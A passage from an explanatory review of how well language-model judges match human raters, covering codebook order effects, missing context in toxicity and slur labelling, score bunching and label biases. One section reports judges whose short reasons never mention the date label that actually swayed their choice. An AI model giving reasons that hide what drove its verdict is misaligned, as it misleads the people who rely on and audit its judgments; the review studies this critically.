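Even with the best codebook prompt, the models' answers depended on the order of the categories. When He and colleagues reversed that order without changing the definitions, 21% of the answers changed. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62% in one order and 63% in the other) because the corrections and the new mistakes nearly cancelled out. A researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the changed answers, but they could matter a great deal if, for example, the new mistakes were concentrated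 in one country or year.

Training can make up for much of the weakness. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral 7B on about 21,000 coded texts from the Pakistan dataset, and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On the manifestos it rose from 0.15 to 0.38, which is still low. However, few researchers have thousands of coded texts for training, and those who do may not need a model to code more.

### A codebook that models applied better than students

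Larger models have done well with a fairly subtle codebook. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, used a survey in which 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 explained whether they would date someone from the other political party. The researchers developed 15 categories from the answers and coded every answer themselves, discussing disagreements until they agreed. Two master's students and a range of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then coded the answers with the same categories.

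The most advanced models matched the researchers' codes more often than the students did. They improved further when Hudde and Taflinger gave them 200 coded answers as training data.

The categories took some interpretation. One respondent would date a Republican "as long as they have common sense". Most people would take this as a yes, since the condition is easy to meet, but under the scheme it counts as "situationally dependent" because there is a condition at all. Another wrote, "They don't believe in healthcare, gun control". The answer never mentions dating, so a coder has to infer that the respondent is unwilling and that the reason is a difference in values, not a dislike of the people themselves.

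This task differed in several ways from the ones on which judges did badly. The models were more capable than the small ones that struggled with the political codebooks, and the categories were closer to everyday meaning. The answers were short, with a median of 11 words, and coding them took no professional training. Because these differences occur together, the results can't show which matters most. Running the same advanced models on the Pakistan codebook would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

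The source of the reference labels also matters. Hudde and Taflinger wrote their categories while reading the answers, so the categories were likely to fit, and they explained the distinctions in a manual of about two pages. The students were not experts and, like the models, had only that manual to work from, so the models did not have to reproduce expert judgment. In the dietetics and mental health study, the experts drew on years of practice to compare answers, while the judge's overall question was only which answer was better. Nobody had told the judge that a psychologist would reject an answer for diagnosing someone from a few vague symptoms.

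## What happens when meaning depends on the speaker or on earlier talk?

The right score for some texts depends on who wrote them or what came before. Human raters often change their scores a great deal when researchers give them that context. Automated judges benefit from explanations of unfamiliar slang, but they have made less use of facts about the speaker, and seeing earlier comments has sometimes moved their labels further from those of human raters. Many studies also gave human raters more information than the judge, so missing information may explain some of the reported errors.

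### One reply, three scores

Suppose an interviewer asks a baseball fan how the stadium's new entry gates worked, and the fan replies, "Yeah, that went well." A rater has to score the fan's satisfaction with the gates from 1 to 5.

| What the rater also knows | Likely meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The fan said earlier, "We were in our seats in five minutes." | Sincere praise | 5 |
| The gates failed that evening, and thousands of fans missed the first inning. | Sarcasm | 1 |
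| The fan said earlier, "Last time it took an hour. Today it was only thirty minutes." | Relief that it was no worse | 3 |

A judge that receives only the reply has no basis for giving different scores, so it will be wrong in at least two of the three cases.

The rater can learn from the question what "that" refers to, and from earlier turns what the fan is comparing it with. Shared events, such as the failed gates, may never come up in the conversation because both people know about them. The manager who bought the gates might also say the same words on the night of the failure, but defensively, and mean them. Local usage can also change the score, since "went well" is stronger praise from people who usually understate things.

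Context can even give meaning to a sentence that seems meaningless. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), two annotators gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score for making sense. They rated it 6, almost fully sensible, after a language model supplied a scene in which flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run.

### Missing context or unused context

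A judge may lack the context it needs, or it may have the context and fail to use it. To tell these apart, researchers can give human raters exactly the same input as the judge, first without the context and then with it. Here are some invented results, scored against the labels of people who knew the whole situation:

| | Reply only | Reply and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% correct | 90% correct |
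| Judge | 60% correct | 65% correct |

A study that gave the conversation only to the people would find a gap of 30 points (90% against 60%). That gap would not show that the judge reads badly, because people do no better than the judge when they see only the reply. But when both have the conversation, the judge is still 25 points behind, so it is failing to use information in the conversation that people can use.

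Readers can't apply this test unless they know what the judge received. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which examines judges of multi-agent AI systems, notes that researchers rarely report such details. The study of teacher interviews, for example, left unclear what its judge received.

### Replies to news comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the largest comparison in which human raters and a model judged toxicity from the same text. It used 1.25 million comments from news sites. The original crowd raters had seen each comment alone, without the comment it replied to (its parent). Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments alone, using the raters' question and definitions, then labelled the replies again with the parent included. People who had seen the parent also labelled 9,903 of the replies, so human and model labels can be compared fairly both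 with and without context.

Context changed the human ratings considerably. Raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2% of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. The newer labels come from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which found that most comments kept the same score and most of the others were rated less toxic. The two sets of labels were collected separately, so differences in the raters or instructions may explain part of the drop.

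Without the parent comment, Haiku already called far more comments toxic than the raters did, 22% compared with 7.6%. It was much more likely to flag non-toxic comments that used the word "you" often. It flagged 12% of those that didn't contain the word and 51% of those that used it or a related form at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, which led Haiku to find toxicity rising with depth when the raters' labels showed no such rise. Showing Haiku the parent comment increased this error, even though "you" in a reply often just refers to the person who wrote the parent. Among replies, Haiku overstated the trend by 1.29 percentage points per level without the parent and by 1.59 with it. Compared with the raters who had also seen the parent, it was off by 2.05 points.

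The parent comment did affect Haiku's judgments. Without it, Haiku flagged 68% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of those to civil comments. With it, Haiku flagged 69% and 73%. Haiku apparently treated an insult as milder when it followed another insult. So a judge can also use context but misinterpret it, and adding more of the conversation won't necessarily fix that.

Yue and Vance also report that context strengthened the link between toxic parent comments and toxic replies in people's labels but weakened it in models' labels. Among human raters, replies to toxic parents were 2.48 times as likely to be labelled toxic without context and 3.36 times as likely with it. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24. But stricter labelling alone can raise the ratio. When Yue and Vance required 80% of the original raters to call a comment toxic instead of 30%, the ratio rose from 1.96 to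 3.72 with no added context. The raters who saw the parent labelled far fewer replies toxic, so strictness may explain much of their increase.

People may find comments more toxic when they see the context. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of raters saw the parent comment and the discussion title, and another saw neither. The share of comments rated toxic was 6.4% with context and 4.4% without. A description in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) suggests the sample was only 250 comments, so the difference would be five comments.

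The 2020 study also found that crowd workers tended to ignore the context completely when the researchers included more of the earlier comments. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was more, less or equally toxic, which workers couldn't answer without reading it. A fair test of an automated judge needs a similar check that the human raters read the context.

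### Who is using the slur

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclamation. The same sentence can then be friendly from a member (an in-group author) and abusive from anyone else.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much a post's perceived harm depends on who wrote it. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Six transgender or non-binary annotators labelled 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if written by an in-group author and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

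The right label therefore changed with the author for at least about two-thirds of the posts. A judge that doesn't know who wrote such a post has to give both versions the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. In the first experiment, the annotators knew the author's identity, but the prompt given to GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral left it out.

A second prompt stated whether the author belonged to the group, which made the inputs much more equal. It also contained the annotators' definition of harm, under which most of the criteria, including using a slur pejoratively, apply only to outsiders. A third prompt added four worked examples with explanations. The table gives F1 for finding the harmful posts by in-group authors:

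| Model | Author not stated | Author stated | Author stated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Stating the author's identity left two of the models scoring only slightly better than a program that called every post harmful, which would score about 0.27. LLaMA 2's error rates imply that it labelled roughly three-quarters of the in-group posts harmful without the author's identity and four-fifths with it. With the worked examples, the share fell to about 30%. The model could evidently take the author into account, but it needed examples of how to do so.

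The models also missed clues within the posts. In one post, the author writes that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" shows that the author belongs to the group being discussed. On 464 posts with such clear signs, no model got an F1 above 0.24 with any prompt. The scores are low partly because few of these posts, probably about 15, were harmful. But we can infer from GPT-3.5's figures that it flagged more than half of the 464 as harmful when the prompt didn't state the author's identity.

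All three models are now old, and Dorn and colleagues had removed 88 cases in which annotators flatly contradicted each other. The right answer is less clear in a newer set of posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities label 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the same community agreed very little, with alphas of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 by slur. Specifying the author's group barely helped, as alpha on whether to report a post as hate speech was 0.18 for an in-group author and 0.15 for an outsider.

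*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) then used the posts to test eight systems, including GPT-4o and several models built for moderation. None reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The annotators had also agreed least with one another about the slur reclaimed there, so uncertain reference labels may explain part of that result.

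In this comparison, the annotators had more information than the models. The annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", whereas the models' basic prompt, as Chance and Chang describe it, contained only the task definition. A second prompt added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use, which changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't provide the contextual judgment the task requires. That may be true, but the definitions also left out the assumption the annotators were given, that the author is in-group. The obvious next experiment is to add that assumption to the prompt.

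### New slang and local rules

Sometimes the missing context is the meaning of a word. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe. One set contained 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ended. Human annotators wrote short explanations of the new terms, and the judges labelled the requests with and without these explanations.

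The explanations raised the average F1 by about 10%, from roughly 0.60 to 0.66. Irrelevant explanations had little effect, so the gain came from the content and not just from a longer prompt. Missing context therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained after the judges had it. The benefit varied by model. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, and Qwen3 did slightly worse.

Giving judges explanations of regional terms and events didn't consistently help them on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges already knew the terms. Only about half the items required local knowledge, which would also dilute any gain. These languages all have plenty of text for models to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less text.

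Even in well-resourced languages, examples of a particular usage can be scarce. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, reports that the data contain far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses. It also notes that people reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures.

Rules differ between places too. Alloula and colleagues write that a request about alcohol is acceptable in many countries but unsafe by the standards of many Arabic-speaking ones. To test whether judges would apply an unfamiliar rule, they changed the safety policy in the prompt. Under one version, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all mentions of sexual content were unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even in a request for help.

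On the multilingual items, more than 15% of the labels should have changed under the new policies, but the judges mostly kept to their usual standard and changed only about 5%. When Alloula and colleagues renamed the categories "safe" and "unsafe" to "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many changes. The definitions were otherwise the same, so the judges must have been able to apply more of the policy than they first did.

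This is strong evidence that the judges didn't use the context, but it doesn't show that people would do better. The correct labels under the new policies followed automatically from the subject and severity that annotators had assigned to each item. Nobody tested whether a person with the same instructions would also hesitate to call a request for help with self-harm "unsafe".

### Judging against a source document

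In some tests of judges, "context" means a document instead of a conversation. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses with the passages they should be based on. In one pair, about the first pick in the NBA draft, one answer adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the passage doesn't support. The judge should prefer the other answer, whether or not the claim is true.

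Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 55.3%, but its results varied greatly by task:

| What decides which response is better | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the passage contains the answer | 96% | – |
| Declining when it doesn't | 48% | – |
| Sticking to the passage | 84% | 59% |
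| Covering the essential points | 48% | 64% |
| Leaving out unnecessary detail | 15% | 27% |

The last row lowers o1's average considerably. Without it, the average would be 67%. The 15% score in that row is worse than guessing, which probably reflects a bias toward longer answers more than difficulty with the passage.

The judges had the relevant passage every time, so missing context can't explain their errors. Confusion about which criterion to apply explains few of them, because results improved only slightly when the prompt named the one criterion that mattered. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six judges and found that the judges had often picked the right response for the wrong reason. Counting only properly justified choices lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

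The main results include no human score on the same pairs, so they don't show how much worse the judges do than people. Some passages are thousands of words long, and people might miss details in them too. Since o1 dates from 2024, the figures are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Knowing when context matters

Some systems let the model decide whether to look for context. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), GPT-5 had to tell whether "they" referred to one person or several, and it could open the web page that each example came from. The author had marked 34 examples as requiring context. When prompted to open pages sparingly, GPT-5 opened the page for only 14 of them.

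GPT-5 was still right on 80% of the other 20, close to the average of 80.8% over all examples in the study's local pilots. Either the text contained more clues than the author thought, or GPT-5 guessed well. Without the instruction to be sparing, it opened the page for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 examples that the author thought were clear without the page.

Automated judges can have trouble deciding whether a user's question depends on the preceding conversation, even when they are given the earlier turns. In *SimXAI* (2026), a judge making this decision agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time in conversations about sentiment analysis, but only 77% in conversations about predicting heart rates.

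Sometimes a judge should ignore the context. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), human annotators and automated judges labelled idioms, phrases such as "kick the bucket" whose meaning doesn't follow from the individual words. Each sentence could come with a picture of its literal meaning, a picture of its figurative meaning, or no picture, and the guidelines required them to use only the sentence. The pictures made the automated judges' labels less stable but no more accurate. A survey team that adds a visitor's earlier comments or profile to the prompt could have the same problem, so it should check whether the extra information makes the scores more accurate.

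## What in the judge produces these errors?

Missing context explains some errors, but automated judges also misjudge texts when they have the same information as human raters. There are four other possible causes. The evidence is strongest that judges have trouble with numbers, because they can give the same score to texts they interpreted differently, or change a score when only the scale changes. Judges may also be misled by surface cues. Experiments show that an irrelevant label can influence a verdict, but they are weaker evidence that such cues make judges miss meaning within a text. It is also plausible that judges read the criteria too literally, though the evidence is limited to a few cases and the judge's own explanations. The plausible cause with the least support is that judges learned lay people's tastes in training.

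Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with a formula that helps to keep these causes apart:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of a text on each criterion, w for the weight given to each assessment, b for general leniency or harshness, and g for the step that turns the result into a number on the scale. A judge that reads a sarcastic "loved" as sincere gets z wrong. A judge that interprets an inference correctly but marks it down for going beyond the speaker's words has an unsuitable w. If a judge detects every difference between two comments and still gives both a 4, the fault is in g. Researchers see only the final score, so they need experiments to find which part failed.

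### Turning a judgment into a number

The clearest failure in g comes from Zhang and Yang's own tests, in which successive versions of three open models scored machine learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although the previous version had spread its scores much more widely. Version 3.2's written comments were still specific to each proposal, and two comments shared, on average, only about 5% of their three-word sequences.

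Zhang and Yang conclude that the model read the proposals correctly and failed only in converting its reading to a score. They also had it list defects without giving a score, and its lists still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Their conclusion is probably right, but the defect lists are weak evidence for it. There were only 12 proposals of each kind, and with so few, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations could easily be chance. The failure also depended on the task and the wording of the prompt. The same model could still tell code reviews apart, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores.

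Milder bunching of scores seems to be common. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), five open models scored political texts from 1 to 9. When scoring 334 survey answers about immigration for fear or worry, two Llama models gave a disproportionate number of them a 6. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of a set of campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8.

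Licht and colleagues suspect that models learn to favor certain numbers in training. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". That could explain a preference for round numbers, but not for 6 or 8. People may bunch their scores too, but this study can't show whether they do, because its human scores came from comparing pairs of texts, not from rating each text on the same 1-to-9 scale.

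The best evidence that bunching hides something comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. Suppose a judge gives one comment a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, and another comment a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. If it outputs the most probable score, both comments get an 8. The weighted average keeps them apart:

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2

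0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4

Licht and colleagues found that these averages usually matched the human scores better than the single most probable score did. Averaging adds no new information about the text, so the model's probabilities must already have reflected differences that the single score did not show.

Averaging helps less when a model is nearly certain of one number. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the adverts almost as well as Qwen 2.5 72B did (rho 0.89 and 0.91), but its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 compared with 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of the apparent errors may not be the models'. Four annotators, two of them study authors, looked again at pairs of survey answers that a model and the original raters had ranked very differently, and they mostly agreed with the model's ranking.

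Judges also respond to the numbers themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale in a rubric, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria alone. They then converted the scores back and checked how many had changed. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the normal rubric twice. These are the results for summaries of news articles:

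| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |

Reversing the rating scale so that 1 meant excellent lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by only 4. Without the repeat, the two would look equally sensitive to the reversal. Across seven judges and five sets of texts, agreement fell by more than two points in 30 of 35 combinations. No people took the same test, and they would probably make mistakes too if the scale were suddenly reversed.

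Much the same team then changed the range of the scale in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5-mini score answers from 0 to 5 and on twelve other scales, then converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 range. Scores moved by more than 10 points for 20% of answers on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, and for 12% on tasks with checkable answers. Rounding on the 0-to-5 scale can't account for gaps that large. But some of the scales were very odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. Ordinary inconsistency must also explain part of the movement, because in the reversal study GPT-5-mini gave the same news summaries the same score only 80% of the time when nothing had changed.

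A judge that consistently scores too low would have an error in b. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked for this error in nearly 40,000 student essays. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored essays by learners of English from 1 to 5 with a short prompt. It scored grammar and writing conventions about one point lower than people did, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. When it gave American school essays a single overall score using a detailed rubric, it was only 0.05 points too low on a six-point scale.

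The model seems to have been strict about language errors in particular rather than harsh in general, which would have lowered all of these scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest this may be because human raters routinely allow for a learner's age and background, while the prompts mentioned neither. They didn't test this or any other cause.

Hong and colleagues cite the essay study as evidence that models under-score regardless of the prompt or model, and they attribute their own low predictions for baseball fans to this tendency. But the near-zero result for overall scores doesn't fit that summary. Other judges have over-scored, including the one that assessed readings of teacher interviews.

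These habits may matter little on simple texts. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models rate single sentences for sentiment and toxicity, the ratings differed from people's by an average of only 0.11 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The choice of scale affected toxicity ratings most. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models over-rated toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and toxic.

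A judge's tendency to round or bunch its scores can blur the difference between a mildly annoyed comment and a rather annoyed one, but it can't easily explain an error as large as giving a sarcastic complaint the top score.

### Labels that sway the verdict

Surface cues are a better candidate for large errors. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges tend to favour longer answers, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) raised a similar concern about the judges behind alignment benchmarks. But longer answers may also be better, so a preference for them doesn't prove that length was the reason. To test whether a surface cue causes the preference, an experiment has to change the cue and keep the content fixed.

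Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with false labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better of two texts for 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt said that one text was from 2025 and the other from 1950. The judges then saw the same pairs with the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose the first text:

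| Judge and texts | First text "2025", second "1950" | First text "1950", second "2025" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

GPT-4o must have changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs of answers when the labels changed places. It also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert, choosing the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the second did.

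*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing a cue's effect with that of a harmless paraphrase, since any change to a prompt can alter the output. Random instability wouldn't produce a 30-point preference for the newer label, but it could easily account for Gemini's four-point difference on stories.

A more serious objection is that the labels were not clearly irrelevant. The judge's task was to pick the more correct and clearer answer, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. The judge had no information showing that the label was false. A person might reasonably use the label too, and the study did not compare the judge with human raters.

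That defence is much weaker for fiction. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six judges. When the date labels were swapped, Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 percentage points, and the other five judges' choices shifted by 9 to 31 points. All six models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

Even the 71-point shift is indirect evidence about subtle meaning. The label was a separate sentence about the text, whereas "loved" in a sarcastic comment is part of what the judge must interpret. A more direct test would be to rewrite sarcastic complaints without their positive words, check with human readers that the meaning is unchanged, and see whether the judge's scores fall. The toxicity judge flagged comments containing "you", which suggests that words within a text can affect a judge's decisions,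 but those comments also differed in other ways.

Automated judges' scores don't always track length, the most familiar surface cue, more closely than human scores do. In the essay study, word count correlated at 0.71 with human scores for the American school essays, but at only 0.47 with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. The model's correlation was higher than the human one on essays by English learners (0.33 compared with 0.18), and the two were about equal on a third set. Kucia and colleagues take the first result to mean that people confuse length with quality, but the longer essays may have been better.

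### Why a judge's reasons don't identify the cause

Asking a judge why it gave a score may not reveal what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, both judges had to give a short reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

Marioriyad and colleagues write that a faithful judge should rarely be swayed by a cue and should often mention it. These expectations conflict, because a judge that ignored the cue would have no reason to mention it. Failing to mention a cue is suspicious only when the cue changed the verdict. Accurate explanations of GPT-4o's verdicts on the factual answers would have mentioned the date at least 30% of the time.

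The prompt made omissions likely, because it asked for only a brief reason, and only after the choice.

Two judges in the 2026 follow-up often mentioned dates when comparing factual answers. Gemma 3 27B did so in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. These reasons were more informative than GPT-4o's. But when the same models compared stories, they almost never mentioned the date, although their choices also shifted by about 30 points. A judge whose reasons are accurate on one task may therefore leave out the deciding factor on another.

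A training experiment suggests one way such gaps can arise. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) used artificial arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, which a model was supposed to solve in steps. When c is 0, the answer is always 0, so the model can skip the subtraction and still be right. The paper reports that such shortcuts make the written steps a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The experiment did not test judges, and arithmetic is very different from reading an interview, so this is only a possible explanation for the gaps in judges.

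Reasons can also be accurate about the text and still fail to explain the score, as Mistral-Small 3.2's comments on the proposals did.

### Literal readings of the criteria

Much of the evidence that literal reading causes these errors comes from judges' stated reasons, which are unreliable, so the case for it is weaker. Han and colleagues infer from their judge's objection to "astonished" that it took "faithful" to mean "adds nothing", but the judge's explanation for its low score may not describe what produced that score.

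The low score may also have come from Amazon's definition of faithfulness. Researchers could test this by having one judge score the same readings under the original definition and under one that explicitly allows reasonable inferences. If "astonished" still scored low under the new definition, the judge would tend to interpret text literally regardless of the definition. If the score rose, the original definition caused the low score.

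There is better evidence that the choice of criterion matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five judges and three people rate answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. A general inability to understand the answers can't explain the drop, because the answers and raters were the same for all three criteria. But the drop doesn't show that the judges read the criteria literally, because they may have missed details that the subjective criteria depended on.

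A rater can notice the right detail and still be unsure how much it should count. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a candidate for the Thai bar reached the correct conclusion and gave the relevant analysis but didn't cite the number of the deciding section. One examiner treated the omission as decisive and gave a 1, while two others treated it as a smaller fault and gave a 7 and an 8. Three language models all named the missing section in their explanations and gave scores in between. Since the models had found the omission, any error was in how much weight they gave it, and the rules allowed more than one weighting. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to settle on one interpretation of a criterion even when several are reasonable.

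Some results count against literal reading as the cause of these errors. A judge that applied its criteria literally should change its verdict when a criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the answers the same. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, changed its verdict on only 17% of the answers by one model and 32% of those by another. When the researchers instead kept the criterion and had a model write one answer that met it and one that broke it, the verdicts differed in only 38% of pairs.

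Some of these apparent errors may come from the test. If a criterion changes from "names the correct dose" to "names an incorrect dose", an answer with no dose fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, and some may not have been true opposites, although Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand. The judge was also a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

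Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. They argue that this shouldn't be possible, but it could happen even if every verdict were correct, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, the program could learn that answers seldom include an exact dose.

The failure to respond to reversed criteria fits better with earlier results on codebooks and safety policies, where judges tended to apply the familiar meaning of a category's name instead of the definition they were given. In the teacher interviews, the judge would similarly have learned to associate "faithful" with checking summaries for invented facts, and would apply that standard whatever the task. This would look like literal reading in the case of "astonished", but the remedy would be different, because a more precise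 definition might not help unless the criterion also had a less familiar name.

### Lay preferences in training

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If most of those people are not specialists, a model could learn to favor answers that lay readers find clear and helpful, and then do the same when it judges a dietitian's advice. In the formula, training would have given those qualities too much weight in w.

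The main support for the hypothesis is that, in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with dietitians and psychologists. But the difference was small, and gaps in GPT-4's knowledge or the general wording of the question could also explain it. GPT-4 could also have learned everyday standards from ordinary text before any preference training.

None of the experiments described here varied who supplied the training preferences, so they provide no direct evidence on whether this affects the judge's errors. Kucia and colleagues name preference training as one possible source of their models' strictness but did not test it. To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one with lay people's choices and the other with experts', and then have both judge new answers. A third copy without preference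 training would show whether the lay taste was already present before that training.

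## How much of the gap is disagreement that people also have?

A judge can differ from a human rater because it misread the text, or because the text allows more than one reading, in which case two careful people might differ too. In a large 2026 test on political texts, recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and they differed most on texts that the coders also disagreed about. So some of what other studies count as judge error is probably disagreement that people also have. But on a few criteria, such as whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings, experts agreed with one another clearly more than a judge agreed with them.

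### What a second person would have scored

Suppose people sort 1,000 survey comments into complaints and other comments. Everyone would give 700 of them the same label, but people would split 60 to 40 on the other 300. Two randomly chosen people would agree on all the clear comments and on 52% of the rest (0.6² + 0.4²), or 85.6% overall.

If a judge agrees with a randomly chosen person on 80% of the comments, it falls 20 points short of perfect agreement. A second person would fall 14.4 points short, so the judge does only 5.6 points worse than a person would. No judge could reach 100%, because even one that always picked the more popular label would agree with a randomly chosen person on only 88% of the comments.

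Researchers can't tell how much of the gap is disagreement that people also have unless they measure how well people agree with one another. That agreement varies widely. Dietitians agreed on the better of two answers 75% of the time, while people who rated short sentences for sarcasm had an alpha of only 0.25.

### Political texts that divided people and models

The broadest test is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random for each question. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled all the texts using the same codebooks. The authors didn't practise together, discuss hard cases or look anything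 up, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

The coders' agreement depended heavily on the question. Alpha was 0.87 for attacks on an opponent and 0.73 for whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy. It was 0.27 for whether advice in a Cold War crisis was mainly about the adversary's politics, and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. In one contested speech, a minister praised a colleague's campaigning and said he would be delighted to meet her. The codebook didn't settle whether courtesies like these count as emotive.

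Nakamura and colleagues divided the 14 questions into two halves by how well the coders agreed. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others:

| Average alpha | Coders with one another | The 12 other models with the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven questions with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven questions with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

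On the harder questions, all 12 models agreed with the coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. This can happen because each coder has personal labelling habits, so a model that usually picks the most common answer will match a randomly chosen coder more often than another coder will.

Similar alphas don't prove that people and models find the same texts difficult, so Nakamura and colleagues checked this separately. They compared each model with one coder at a time, separating texts where the other two coders agreed from texts where they disagreed. When the other two disagreed, average agreement between model and coder fell from about 89% to 66% on the easier questions and from about 81% to 65% on the harder ones.

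With three coders and two labels, whenever two coders disagree the third must be in the majority. The 65% and 66% therefore show how often the average model sided with the majority on texts that split the coders two to one. From these figures, and from the number of split texts, we can roughly estimate how often the average model rejected a label that two coders had agreed on, and compare it with the third coder:

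| When two coders agreed | Third coder chose the other label | Average model chose the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with higher agreement | 7% | 9% |
| Questions with lower agreement | 16% | 14% |

So the average model was about as likely as a third person to break with two people who agreed.

The same figures show that some of the models' disagreements were on texts that did not divide the coders. All three coders agreed on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts, and the average model contradicted them on roughly 8% of those. These 80 or so texts make up more than a third of all its departures from the majority label. Some of the model's labels may be defensible readings that none of the coders chose, but these texts are the best place to look for real errors.

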